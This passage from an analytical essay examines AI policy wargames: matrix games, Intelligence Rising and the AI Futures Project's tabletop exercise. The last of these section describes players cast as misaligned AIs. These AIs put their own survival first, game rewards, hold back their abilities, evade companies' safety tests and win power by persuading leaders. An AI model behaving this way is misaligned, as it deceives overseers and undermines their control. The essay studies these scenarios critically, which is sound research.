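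But a seat also brings one action per turn, however powerful the role. In Mouat's example, a game about the Baltic, Russia faces seven other states and so makes one move for every seven against it. He would rather merge several of those states into blocs than give Russia extra moves. Another of his solutions is to start with the two main opponents and let the others act only when events become more important to them than their own affairs. Either way, the designer decides how much each side can do, so an AI game with three regulators and one company will probably produce a lot of regulation.

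### What is hard to argue

A game with six roles and six turns has 36 actions. If it lasts three hours, each action gets about five minutes for the argument, the objections and the roll. These limits exclude some things that matter a great deal to the future of AI.

Matrix games tend to leave out slow trends. Under Mouat's rules, a situation stays as it is until an argument changes it, except that the facilitator may continue a process already under way, such as refugees leaving a city. A gradual fall in the price of computer chips isn't any player's move. The designers can write such a trend into the scenario, but then it is their forecast, and the players have not tested it. Matrix games also compress large projects. Mouat advises that none should need more than three successful arguments, since otherwise one project dominates the game.

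Matrix games also handle quantities poorly. The union's player said the strike would cause a six-month delay, but the group argued only about whether the strike would happen, not how long the delay would be. Mouat records gains in morale or popularity with counters showing happy and sad faces, and admits that the lack of numbers can frustrate analysts.

Some questions take too long to explain during a game. A player can explain in one sentence why a crane driver fears for his job, but explaining whether a new training method has made Northgate's model more likely to deceive its testers could take an hour, and the experts might still disagree. Mouat allows an expert panel to rule on technical points and postpones long discussions until after the game. Without such a panel, players have good reason to choose actions that everyone at the table can follow, so the run contains more strikes and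 summits than changes inside the models.

Secret moves are as awkward here as under consensual adjudication. A player may write one on paper, and the facilitator judges it when later events reveal it. Mouat wants few of these, mainly for traps such as the email server full of fake documents that Emmanuel Macron's campaign prepared for hackers in 2017. In an AI game, Northgate could set the same trap with a worthless copy of its model. But Mouat would have players argue most spying openly, so the Chinese team would have to propose its theft in front of Northgate's players.

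Fluent speakers have an advantage throughout. *Modern Crises Scenarios for Matrix Wargames*, by Curry and Price, quotes the designer Peter Perla's praise that in these games "knowledge, imagination, and persuasiveness dominate". The role of persuasiveness is also a weakness. Mouat warns that the need for language skills may skew play in multinational groups, and that loud or senior people can shape an argument if the discussion goes on too long. He interrupts people who interrupt, and has the most senior person vote last. The probability cards also help, but a good speech can still sway everyone who heard it.

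A reader of Cordery's post asked how players can prove that their arguments rest on facts rather than hopes. Cordery replied that arguments with a proper basis in history tend to do better. In *Save Gordon!* the umpire could ask whether a British government might really have fallen over Ireland. Participants in an AI game set in 2029 have much less history to draw on, so they have to rely more on whether an argument sounds right.

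### Matrix games on AI and cyber operations

Few published matrix games deal with AI, and the nearest cases concern cyber operations. Mouat mentions one that the Defence Academy of the United Kingdom uses on its Cyber Operational Awareness Course, but he does not report who played it or what came of it. For cyber scenarios he suggests turns of two to four weeks of game time, which gives players time to study a target and write code before attacking in a later turn. He also finds the format convenient for these scenarios because players argue about actions and results without going into classified technical detail.

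Curry's detailed example is a confrontation short of war in the Baltic, which he uses partly to show the method's difficulties. AI exercises with published findings tend to use other formats. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, for instance, covers sessions in the Day After format. So the case for using matrix games on AI rests mostly on experience with wars, elections and emergencies.

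Training magazine's *Use Matrix Games in Training* recommends matrix games and calls them suitable for novice designers. Mouat agrees that they are quick to design, but lists the need for an experienced facilitator and a "paucity of academic research" among their drawbacks.

A fair comparison of matrix games with seminar wargames would not be difficult to organise. Groups of similar players could get the same AI scenario, with half playing under matrix rules and half holding a seminar wargame with a free adjudicator. Outside experts who did not know which format had produced each record could then count the distinct actions in it and judge how many of the stated reasons were sound. Mitchard and Ng say that organisers can prepare a matrix game in several hours, although one week-long Australian event took about eight weeks to prepare. Ten four-hour games in each format would take 80 hours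 of play.

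## Intelligence Rising and its model of AI progress

Intelligence Rising mixes rigid and free adjudication. Fixed rules and dice determine how AI research advances, and a facilitator rules on whatever else the players attempt. Its designers have published a list of patterns they saw over several years of play. For most of these they name the rule involved, so readers can check how much of the pattern was built into the game.

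### From free play to fixed rules

In the free-form games, which continued until 2019, Avin and colleagues told players to be realistic but not too cautious, so about one action in ten should be something they thought had only a 10 per cent chance of happening. In one of these games, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1 per cent, a universal basic income and a Chinese city on Mars awaiting its first 10,000 citizens. Someone had also built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and sources in the game put the chance that it was safe at between 25 and 75 per cent. The facilitator had decided both the pace of technology and the effect of every action.

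Avin and colleagues found it hard to identify patterns in games this varied, and they expected a more constrained game to make them clearer. A constrained game does make patterns clearer, but its constraints produce some of them.

The first structured version came out of a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. Its technology tree was so large that players often picked research options at random, took the first one that seemed good enough, or headed for a single distant technology. After a second workshop in February 2020 and the start of the pandemic, the designers moved the game online and cut the tree down to two "lanes". One covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. The designers also wrote down how teams win and lose, and added "concerns", which are harmful side effects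 of AI products that players can try to reduce.

### The rules of the online version

The game usually has four teams: the American and Chinese governments, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each team has scores for soft power (persuasion and attraction), hard power (military force), cyber power and budget. It also has units of AI "talent", which represent researchers and, in the later rules, data and computing power. The teams share one global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

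Players learn the rules from a short set of slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. A team wins if it keeps one of its four scores 3 higher than the next highest for a full turn. It also wins if it safely develops one of two transformative technologies, AGI or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of specialised systems that would together be about as capable. Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0, or if anyone develops a transformative technology without enough safety measures.

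A game has four to six turns, each of which takes about half an hour and represents two years. In each turn, a team takes two free-form policy actions, at least one of them in public, and assigns all its talent to research or products, openly or in secret. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices at once. The designers limited policy actions to two so that teams would have to ration their attention.

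Four teams each take two actions per turn for four to six turns, which produces 32 to 48 policy actions. A matrix game produces about as many, but in Intelligence Rising the players don't have to argue for their actions, and one person rules on all of them.

### A turn from allocation to narration

In an invented example of a second turn, Alphabet's players have five units of talent, including one they gained by finishing the General Language Model card the turn before. They assign three to Prompt Continuation, a product that adds 1 to their budget score, and two to the next level of the language lane. They publicly open a research centre in Europe and secretly strengthen their computer security. The Chinese team publicly pays for new chip factories and secretly tries to break into Alphabet's network. The American team uses both its actions publicly, offering more visas to AI researchers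 and campaigning for a privacy law. Tencent's players recruit students.

Research comes first. In the 2020 rules, a project gets one six-sided die for each unit of talent, and a 5 or 6 is a success, according to the slides. Alphabet's three dice for the product show 2, 5 and 6, so the product works. The two dice for basic research show 2 and 4, so that project makes no progress.

The break-in depends more on the facilitator. She gives the Chinese team four dice because its cyber power is high, and she requires two successes because Alphabet has just improved its security. The chance of at least two successes on four dice is 41 per cent, and it would have been 80 per cent if she had required only one. The Chinese team rolls 1, 5, 5 and 6, and gets in.

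She then narrates the two years. Alphabet's product is popular, its budget rises, and machine-written news stories flood social media. Since nobody has acted against disinformation, she lowers global stability from 7 to 6. She tells the Chinese players in a private message that they have copies of Alphabet's research, but does not tell Alphabet's players. The American players start the third turn with two actions again, and may now have to use one on disinformation.

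### What the tree assumes about progress

The research dice contain a forecast. If one success is enough to complete a project, a team that puts *n* units of talent into it succeeds in a given turn with probability

1 − (2/3)ⁿ,

which is 33 per cent for one die, 56 for two, 70 for three, 80 for four and 87 for five.

The tree has four levels, with the transformative systems at the top. As a rough model, suppose a team tries for one level per turn and needs one success to complete it. A team rolling three dice a turn completes all four levels within six turns in 75 per cent of games, and a team rolling five dice does so in 97 per cent. If two companies each roll three dice independently, the chance that at least one finishes in that time is 94 per cent. These are not the game's true odds, because the real tree has two lanes and the facilitator can ask for more successes, but talent also grows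 during play, which raises the odds.

In this model, chance affects when AI advances but not where it leads. No level turns out to be impossible or to need an idea that nobody has. A long stall can happen only through bad luck or the players' choices. Players must assign all their talent every turn, so they can't cause a stall by doing nothing, but they can put the talent into safety research or ordinary products, or agree on a pause. In the 2020 games, Avin and colleagues noticed that almost all groups kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could, even when earlier advances had proved risky. The requirement to assign all talent makes that behaviour even more likely.

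### Forty-three games and three facilitators

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' study of the game, published in *Futures* in 2025, draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Avin facilitated 20 of them, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, and some games had more than one facilitator. All three helped design the game and co-wrote the study.

After a game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recounting the main events and rating the prominence of eleven themes, such as espionage or agreements between states. Only 17 games (40 per cent) have a form. About a quarter of the games had a report written for the client. For many of the others, the facilitators had to rely on memory, sometimes of games played almost four years earlier.

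The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games. He gave each facilitator the forms from that person's own games. Working alone, each facilitator then listed what decision-makers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and behaviours recur in play, and how their own views had changed. In a joint session led by Saeri, the three facilitators put their answers on virtual sticky notes, grouped them and named each group. The answers about recurring storylines and behaviours formed twelve groups.

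Listing answers separately kept the facilitators from copying one another in the session, but they had already built the game together and shared lessons for years. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three sets of reflections are not independent. They also describe most patterns with phrases such as "often" or "in quite a few games", so a reader can't tell whether an event happened in 15 games or 35. The study is best read as the considered recollections of three people who know the game very well.

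### Sorting the patterns

One way to tell whether a pattern comes from the rules or the players is to imagine players with quite different opinions using the same rules. If the pattern would probably still appear, the rules are producing it, and if it would probably disappear, it reflects the players. The first two columns of this table come from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, but the verdicts in the third do not.

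| Recurring pattern | Mechanic listed beside it | Relation to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Global stability falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn | Global stability score | Nearly guaranteed |
| Nationalising companies is easier in China | None, but the example describes extra checks for the US | Nearly guaranteed |
| Teams spy on and hack each other | Cyber power, secret actions, win conditions | Allowed |
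| Somebody breaks an AI treaty | Optional secret defection check | Allowed |
| The Chinese government and company act as one | Separate Chinese government and company teams | Partly against the rules |
| Military force matters little until the end | Hard power score, computing power | Partly against the rules |

### Patterns the rules nearly guarantee

Falling stability is the clearest case of a result shaped by the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and generate concerns unless governments act early, and they report that in most games companies do race ahead and governments can't keep up. Every government has the same two actions per turn however many concerns have accumulated, and it also has a rival to watch. The stability score usually drops four or five points by the fourth turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute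 this mainly to unmitigated concerns and to hostile acts between the United States and China. The designers chose the starting value of 7 and the concerns that could lower it, and facilitators decided what counted as mitigation, so the fall is very weak evidence of how stable the real world would be.

The facilitators saw government players struggle to think of effective regulation, and some were still working on data governance when companies were close to radically transformative AI. The two-action limit could explain this, or the players may have lacked ideas. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which reflects scholarly work on how to govern the most advanced AI, but the study excludes the games that used it. Comparing the two sets of games would help distinguish these explanations. If government players still reacted late when they had the policy tree, a lack of ideas would be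 a poor explanation.

The designers' assumption about nationalisation is easy to miss because it appears only in the example. When the American team tries to take over a company, the facilitator requires an additional check, which can be a roll that represents opposition in Congress or a contest of soft power that represents a legal challenge from the company. If every check has a 56 per cent chance of success, an American attempt that needs two checks succeeds 31 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a Chinese attempt that needs one. Facilitators also differed somewhat in how they ruled on nationalisation.

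The assumption is reasonable, since American courts and legislators can obstruct a president who wants to seize a company. But a game that starts from this assumption can't confirm it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues nonetheless attribute the Chinese side's greater success in coordinating safe AI largely to the ease of nationalisation, and they recommend that the United States consider preparing a legal route to nationalisation in advance. There may be good arguments for that advice, but they have to come from law and history.

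Two smaller patterns that the facilitators report also follow from the dice. Disruptions to the chip supply slow AI down without stopping it. A blockade lowers a team's research capacity, but a team that drops from three dice to two still has a 56 per cent chance of success, down from 70. Only a team with no dice left stops altogether. Players also put a lot of effort into acquiring talent, which is good play because each unit of talent adds a die.

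### Patterns the rules allow

The rules encourage espionage but don't require it. Each team may take one of its two actions in secret every turn, so four teams playing five turns can take up to 20 secret actions in total. The slides mention hacking as something players can do, and a big enough lead in cyber power wins the game outright. As with the thefts discussed earlier, the result mainly shows what players want.

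Some details do suggest that players were influenced by more than the rules. They did not rely only on the cyber score, and in one example the Chinese team bribed Chinese employees of Western companies to reveal secret research. The facilitators also had the impression that players thought a cyberattack broke fewer norms than a military one. This could reflect how people really think, but secrecy is another possible explanation, because teams can build up cyber power unseen while hard power usually grows in public.

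Treaties to slow AI down or develop it jointly were rare. In the few games that had one, an optional rule let the facilitator ask each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. The facilitator, who also told them how easy cheating would be, based this on how much effort had gone into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated.

This sounds like a gloomy finding about treaties, but the number of parties matters a great deal. If each of four teams cheats with probability *d*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

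1 − (1 − *d*)⁴.

With *d* at 25 per cent, that comes to 68 per cent, so "usually at least one defection" is compatible with each team keeping its word three times out of four. Asking players directly probably also raises the number of cheats, since some would not have thought of it. Still, real governments can always cheat too, and the players made the choice themselves. But a player can cheat by writing "defect" in a private message, without any of the obstacles an actual company would face, such as employees who object or talk to journalists.

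The facilitators also noticed that several teams often reach radically transformative AI together on the last turn. This happens partly because the game resolves each turn's actions simultaneously, so two companies that finish 18 months apart can fall within the same two-year turn. Published research also contributes, and the facilitator sometimes makes the last breakthrough available to everyone as an independent discovery.

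### Patterns that cut against the rules

The rules present the Chinese government and Tencent as separate teams, and each can win without the other. Yet their players often spent most of the game around the same table and planned their actions together, although nobody had told them to. Having two states and one company from each encourages players to pair up, but it doesn't explain why American companies frequently acted without telling their government and the Chinese company rarely did. Since most of these games took place in Europe and North America, the difference probably reflects how Western players picture China. That is useful to know about people who work on AI policy, but it is much weaker evidence of how Tencent would behave.

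The win condition treats hard power and cyber power alike, so players could have started arms races from the first turn. Instead, hard power seldom played a major role before the endgame, and conflict over Taiwan, though common, was rarely decisive. The rules may explain some of this restraint, because a team has to hold its lead for a full turn to win, and the other teams can see an army growing and respond. Still, in about a third of the most recent games, the Chinese team invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories to get computing power.

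A third example, which is not in the table, comes from the paper's discussion of misconceptions about AI. Under the rules, a company that gets far enough ahead in budget wins. Players frequently objected to the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that these players may have had trouble imagining an extreme outcome, and they point to the power of the East India Company in the 1700s. They grant that the players may instead have understood markets correctly. Objections like this are worth recording carefully because they are among the few moments when the game tests its designers' beliefs. When players go along with a rule, it is hard to know whether they find it realistic or are just playing.

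Players sometimes also agreed to pause AI development before reaching the top of the tree, even though a safe system at the top would have won someone the game. The facilitators say that these pauses often prevented catastrophe but are perhaps less realistic.

### The designers' limits and their defence

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the same people designed the game, ran it and reported on it, and that these people pushed its stories in particular directions, both knowingly and unknowingly. They recruited new facilitators through their own professional networks. The three facilitators in the study are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and their players came mostly from groups already interested in AI.

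They also name a gap in the list of teams. The companies in the game were giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, and start-ups appeared only as injects, although much of the most innovative AI came from start-ups. The designers had chosen Microsoft mainly because it invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed that the partnership would last. A quarrel between a start-up's founder and the large company financing it, for instance, could therefore occur in a run only if the players invented it. The designers have since changed this. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, a report from March 2025, describes company teams that can represent OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, with Google as a possible addition when there are more players.

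Part of their defence is that only a few actors can steer AI, because doing so takes so much money, talent and computing power. They say that in the early free-form games, teams without advanced AI research or direct authority over it had few options and little effect. That is a sensible reason for a small cast, but the facilitator decided how much effect each team had in those games. A facilitator who believed that courts or trade unions mattered could have reached the opposite conclusion.

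They also argue that the game is informative because players can attempt almost anything, and because at least 39 of the 43 games included somebody who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so. Such players are less likely to propose absurd moves, but more likely to share the designers' expectations. The facilitators' opinions also shifted over the years. Running the game made them more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese lead, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They were persuaded partly by what the players did and partly by their own rules, which they had watched in action dozens of times.

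The best evidence in the game's favour concerns the technology tree. The designers made AI advance faster than their own median estimates, both to make players consider that progress might be quicker than expected and to keep the game's politics familiar by using a short timeline. By 2024 they had concluded, to their chagrin, that the accelerated version was closer to reality than their estimates had been. None of the game's political patterns has been tested against outside events in this way. The test was informal, however, because the designers judged their own tree and the study contains no dated predictions that somebody else could score. Even if the tree was right about the pace of research, that would not show that the extra checks on American nationalisation were right.

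## The AI Futures Project's exercise, in which someone plays the AI

The AI Futures Project is a non-profit forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI. Its tabletop exercise starts when AI can already outdo human programmers, whereas in Intelligence Rising, building a transformative AI usually decides the outcome. One participant plays the AI and has to decide whom it would deceive, what it would demand and whether it would help to build its own successor.

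### How a session runs

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the exercise takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Play begins at the April 2027 point in the project's written scenario. At that point, an American company has just built a superhuman coder, China has stolen the weights and runs its own copy, and research is speeding up on both sides.

Another version starts in January 2028, when the leading American company has an AI that works like a remote employee. The event page *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, lists the roles as the US government, the company's leadership and safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rules on contested actions, using dice for the uncertain ones. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one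 to three months.

The game master adjudicates freely, with some dice, which is a heavy load for one person. One former player wished the game could respond faithfully to creative strategies, and felt it was limited by how little time the game master had to make rulings. The Montréal players were told to act as their actor realistically would, whereas Avin had encouraged his early players to try some long shots. An instruction like Montréal's probably makes runs more believable and less surprising.

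The pace of AI progress comes from the written scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. During 2027 its leading AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task, mainly because AI does more and more of the research. The scenario measures this with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 3, a company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would have in three weeks without AI. The scenario attributes about half of current progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a multiplier of *m* therefore speeds up progress as a whole by roughly

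(1 + *m*)/2,

so a multiplier of 3 doubles the pace. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the year's advance could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which means anything from about ten weeks to five years. A session normally plays the central guess, and the players can depart from it by agreeing to slow down.

### Rolling dice for the AI's values

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen people. He first rolled dice to determine his character's values. Adler and the organisers think nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones might be aligned (share human values) or misaligned (pursue something else). Adler's roll produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival above doing right by humanity.

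Other draws have mixed aligned and misaligned goals. In one run the AI was obedient to its specification (the document in which a company sets out how its model should behave) but also had a short-sighted habit of gaming its rewards. A player in that run called the mixture optimistic and the run unrealistic.

Because the dice set the AI's values, the exercise can't show how likely misalignment is. The organisers report that the AI sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't, but that partly reflects the odds they set. A run can show what people do when they don't know whether their AI is aligned. According to one second-hand account, a Western AI was aligned but kept holding back its abilities, and the other Western players assumed the worst and were horrified. After the game, the AI's player explained that it had been ensuring a smooth transition.

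People playing the AIs have also found moves that the written scenario lacks. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned system called Agent-4 plans to build a successor loyal to Agent-4. In one run of the exercise, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to build more powerful systems because they did not expect to be able to control them. People who follow the exercise disagree about how realistic this is. A misaligned AI might reason that a rival company's AI will go ahead anyway, which is the argument that keeps human companies racing. Its training might also favour convenient beliefs, such as that current methods will keep its successor loyal. And if it is only slightly better at alignment research than people, it may solve the problem and have no reason to refuse. But a more capable AI should see the danger more clearly than human companies do, and may find it easier to coordinate.

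No run can show what a real superintelligence would do, because a human supplies the AI's reasoning. Adler says the plans he made as the AI were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's. The facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's moves succeed more often, but those rulings depend on the facilitator's belief about what a superintelligence could do. So the AI may plan too poorly and succeed too often in the same run.

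### The circle between the game and *AI 2027*

The exercise and the scenario have shaped each other. According to *AI 2027*'s main page, about 25 tabletop exercises informed the text. The team page gives the number of exercises as "more than a dozen" and the number of different participants as hundreds. At 8 to 14 players a session, 25 sessions would have 200 to 350 places and a dozen would have 96 to 168, so the higher figure fits better with hundreds of participants.

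Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They say the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than usual discussions do and gave them a better sense of the strategic landscape. The finished scenario now gives players their starting position and the expected pace of AI progress.

The organisers chose April 2027 because it is the last point in the scenario that feels to them at all like a robust prediction. They consider it unlikely that governments will intervene strongly before somebody automates the work of a research engineer, or that any company's security will be good enough to prevent theft by China in the near future. They also think the race is getting closer. Every run that starts in April 2027 takes these judgements as given, so a player can't show that a government would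 have acted in 2026 or that the theft would have failed.

The organisers report that most runs end with superintelligence and every run has cyberattacks. Both results depend heavily on the starting position, which includes a theft and an AI already speeding up research. Thirty runs that reach superintelligence are therefore not thirty separate confirmations of the scenario's timetable. The other outcomes they report depend more on the players. Sometimes governments are "asleep at the wheel" and the leading company takes power, sometimes China invades Taiwan, and a few runs escalate to a third world war.

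The exercise and the scenario also involve some of the same people. Adler, for example, is among those thanked for reviewing the text of *AI 2027*. Despite this circularity, the exercise can expose mistakes in the scenario, as the AIs' refusal to build successors might have done, but it is much worse at confirming the parts that no participant questions.

### Plan A and Optimal China

Two runs of the exercise make a useful pair because the organisers assigned caution and competence to one government in the first and to the other in the second. One participant played in both and later compared them but, following a confidentiality rule, did not say in which role they had played.

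In the first run, Plan A, the US government was more competent and far more worried about AI than the organisers expect the real one to be, and it led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The humans paused and won easily. The AI Futures Project has since recommended a similar plan in another written scenario, *AI 2040*, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

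In the second run, called Optimal China, the Chinese government was the cautious and competent one, and it considered both extinction-level risk and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The American companies, the AI safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the organisers expect them to, and the AIs won easily.

The participant explains this in terms of bargaining power. If talks fail, the United States will probably win the race, with some risk that the AI takes over. China has little to lose by accepting whatever a cautious American government proposes, but it has nothing to offer one that is ahead in the race and does not fear a takeover.

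A small model, which is not part of the exercise, makes the argument easier to check. Let *p* be the chance that the United States wins the race, and *q* a government's estimate of the chance that the winner's AI takes over. Count control of the whole future as 100 points, and assume that a pause removes the risk of a takeover. Without a deal, the American government expects 100(1 − *q*)*p* points and the Chinese government expects 100(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). Suppose *p* is 90 per cent, a cautious government puts *q* at 50 per cent, and an unworried one puts it at zero.

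- With a cautious United States and an unworried China, the Americans expect 45 points without a deal and the Chinese 10. That leaves 45 points to share, so an agreement is easy.
- With a cautious China and an unworried United States, the Americans expect 90 points and the Chinese 5. Only 5 points are left to share.

China could still get a deal in the second case if it accepted less than a tenth of the future. But the organisers had ruled out this easiest way to a pause by telling the China player that American dominance was unacceptable. Threats could also widen the range of deals the United States would accept, by making failed talks worse for it. Kokotajlo thought that China could have played more aggressively, though the run began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left it little time.

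The pair compares two of four possible combinations:

| | China as expected | China cautious and competent |
|---|---|---|
| **US as expected** | Not in the pair | AIs won easily |
| **US cautious and competent** | Humans won easily by pausing | Not in the pair |

Both governments behave differently in the two runs. The results fit the view that American caution is what counts, but they can't show whether Chinese caution achieved anything. To test that, the organisers would need to compare Optimal China with a run in which neither government is unusually cautious. Ordinary sessions of the exercise come close to this, but the organisers describe the outcomes only as varied.

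The AI player draws new goals for each run, so the two human teams may have faced quite different opponents. China also sought support for a counterproposal from economic partners such as Brazil, but they were afraid to oppose the United States. If the facilitator played the rest of the world, as in Montréal, then it was the facilitator who decided that Brazil would be afraid, and another facilitator might have let Brazil sign.

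Chance could also have produced the contrast. Suppose the change of governments made no difference and humans won any run with probability *w*. The chance of a human win under Plan A and an AI win under Optimal China would then be

*w*(1 − *w*),

which is 25 per cent when *w* is one half and lower for any other value. With three independent runs of each design and the same clean split, the figure would be at most (1/4)³ = 1/64, or under 2 per cent. Six runs would take about 24 hours of play. That both wins were easy adds a little to the evidence, but a treaty signed early can make everything after it look easy.

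The pause in Plan A also needs scrutiny, because the brief for the American role already included leading one. Turner and Kokotajlo (2025) write in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that they wanted the project's next scenario to have the United States and China agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. They then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, much of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. They also warn that countries in such an agreement would probably look for ways out. In Intelligence Rising, at least one team usually cheated on the treaties. An easy win by pausing should therefore count for less if nobody at the table had to check compliance or had an opportunity to cheat.

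### How the AIs won, and how many there were

The AI in Optimal China sought power but accepted some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed this because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. The AI also aimed to follow its specification, for which the players used OpenAI's real one. They read it as putting principles such as human rights first and obedience to the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) second. So during a power struggle inside an American company, it mattered a great deal who physically controlled the computers and wrote that prompt.

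Much of the AIs' success in these games comes from persuasion, which can work early, when the AI is very persuasive but not yet superhuman. Once AI is good enough, everyone with power needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs can use any quarrel between humans to advance their goals. Even an AI that accepts correction can become dangerous this way, because the people it influences may rewrite its specification to match its values.

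The participant who compared the two runs doubted that real AIs will be as persuasive as those in the games. The doubt is reasonable because nobody at the table can demonstrate superhuman persuasion. If the AI player says that the president now trusts his AI adviser, either the president's player goes along with it or the facilitator rules that it worked, so a person decides how persuasive the AI is. A run can still show which people an AI would try to influence and what it would ask of them.

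Optimal China also prompted a dispute about whether a few AIs can represent millions. One reader expected an AI's goals to come mostly from its system prompt and the software around it, within limits set by the specification. Copies of one model working for different users would then be separate AIs with separate goals, and there would be thousands or millions of them at the same level of ability. Representing them as one to four AIs with different prompts would be a drastic simplification.

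The reply was that the run did include many small AIs, but computing power was very unevenly divided. The copies in OpenAI's data centres shared essentially the same prompt and made up about 20 per cent of the world's AI population at first, and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest groups had around 90 per cent of the computing power, the money and the access to powerful people. The rest could cause trouble and give warnings but had little power.

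This answers the objection only if the copies inside one company act together. A company can write their prompts to make them cooperate, but different departments could give them conflicting tasks. In Optimal China, the AI player often had AIs with different prompts come into conflict. The public's AIs had little effect in that run, but the participant thought they could have mattered if there had been a pause. So a game with only a few AI factions may be least reliable when it represents a pause, which is how the humans won under Plan A.

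The division of computing power can also change during play. In Optimal China, non-nuclear missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's stock of AI computing power. New chips, most of them from Taiwan, then mattered more. If strikes destroy three quarters of the stock, one month's production becomes four times as large a share of what remains. A new kind of AI that needed different chips could have the same effect without a war.

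### The planned online version

In a 2025 post, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project looked for a developer to build an online version. Language models could play the other characters, so a session would need no facilitator, and the eventual goal was millions of players. The project expected this version to look and feel very different from the in-person exercise but teach similar things. One commenter urged the team to design it from the start for any mix of people and language models, because that would be hard to add later.

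An online game could run the two missing combinations of American and Chinese caution many times, with the AI's goals held fixed. The players would then be bargaining with a language model's portrayal of the Chinese government, and if every session used the same model, any mistake in that portrayal would recur each time.

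## RAND's crisis exercises, in which the scenario is written beforehand

In RAND's crisis exercises, the organisers write the events in advance, whereas players in the AI Futures Project's exercise can change what happens after April 2027. A RAND group hears about a crisis, discusses what the government should do, and then hears a second instalment of news, which is the same whatever the group recommended. The second turn is therefore one large inject, with nothing to adjudicate. A session produces lists of questions that participants could not answer, capabilities they wished the government had, and plans they wanted to have ready.

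### The Day After method

RAND first used the format in the early 1990s, in a study for the US Air Force on how to respond to the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe groups of 6 to 12 people who acted as advisers to the president and worked through three steps:

1. On "the day of", the group faces a nuclear crisis, such as a hostile state brandishing a new weapon.
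2. On "the day after", somebody has used a nuclear weapon in the same crisis.
3. On "the day before", the group goes back months or years and considers how to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

At each step the group wrote a memo to the president. *Pre-mortems and the Day After Game* (2009), a post on a wargaming blog, compares the method to a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why.

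RAND wanted to survey opinion among people in Washington who help make defence policy. The researchers considered a literature review, but it would have missed everyone who doesn't publish. Interviews would have taken too long, and the answers to a questionnaire would have depended too much on its wording. They also considered a two-sided game in which one team played the new nuclear power. They rejected it because each game might have gone differently, making the participants' ideas hard to compare, and because running it would have distracted the researchers from watching. The exercise they chose has no opposing team and is closer to an opinion survey, with the scenario as the question, than to the Northgate game.

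The 1993 findings cover four scenarios with 239 participants. Most groups were inclined to stay out of crises in the former Soviet Union and South Asia, but favoured military engagement in the Middle East and Korea, preferably without nuclear weapons. Millot and colleagues say they found the main schools of thought, but do not claim that the results are statistically relevant.

RAND soon applied the method to computer networks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995, with more than 170 participants in all. In the scenario, set around 2000, Iran tries to bring down the Saudi monarchy and attacks American and Saudi information systems. In most groups, participants thought the threat was more serious at the end than at the beginning. But the designers say they deliberately packed "high end"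 versions of the cyber threats they had come across into one short period. Participants who spend a day with such a scenario will probably leave more worried, whether or not the real danger is large.

### Two hours as the president's advisers

The current series, called Infinite Potential, is about AGI and other advanced AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. A session takes two hours, has 10 to 16 participants and requires no preparation. Participants usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. The role-play is light, so someone playing the Secretary of State speaks for that department's interests but need not follow them or imitate any real secretary.

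An expert briefs the group on the crisis, which takes place 12 to 18 months in the future. Unless the scenario specifies otherwise, participants assume that technology and politics have hardly changed. They diagnose the problem, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs present, and recommend a response. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and at the end participants reconsider their first recommendation. Only some sessions include the old third step, in which participants go back to a time before the crisis.

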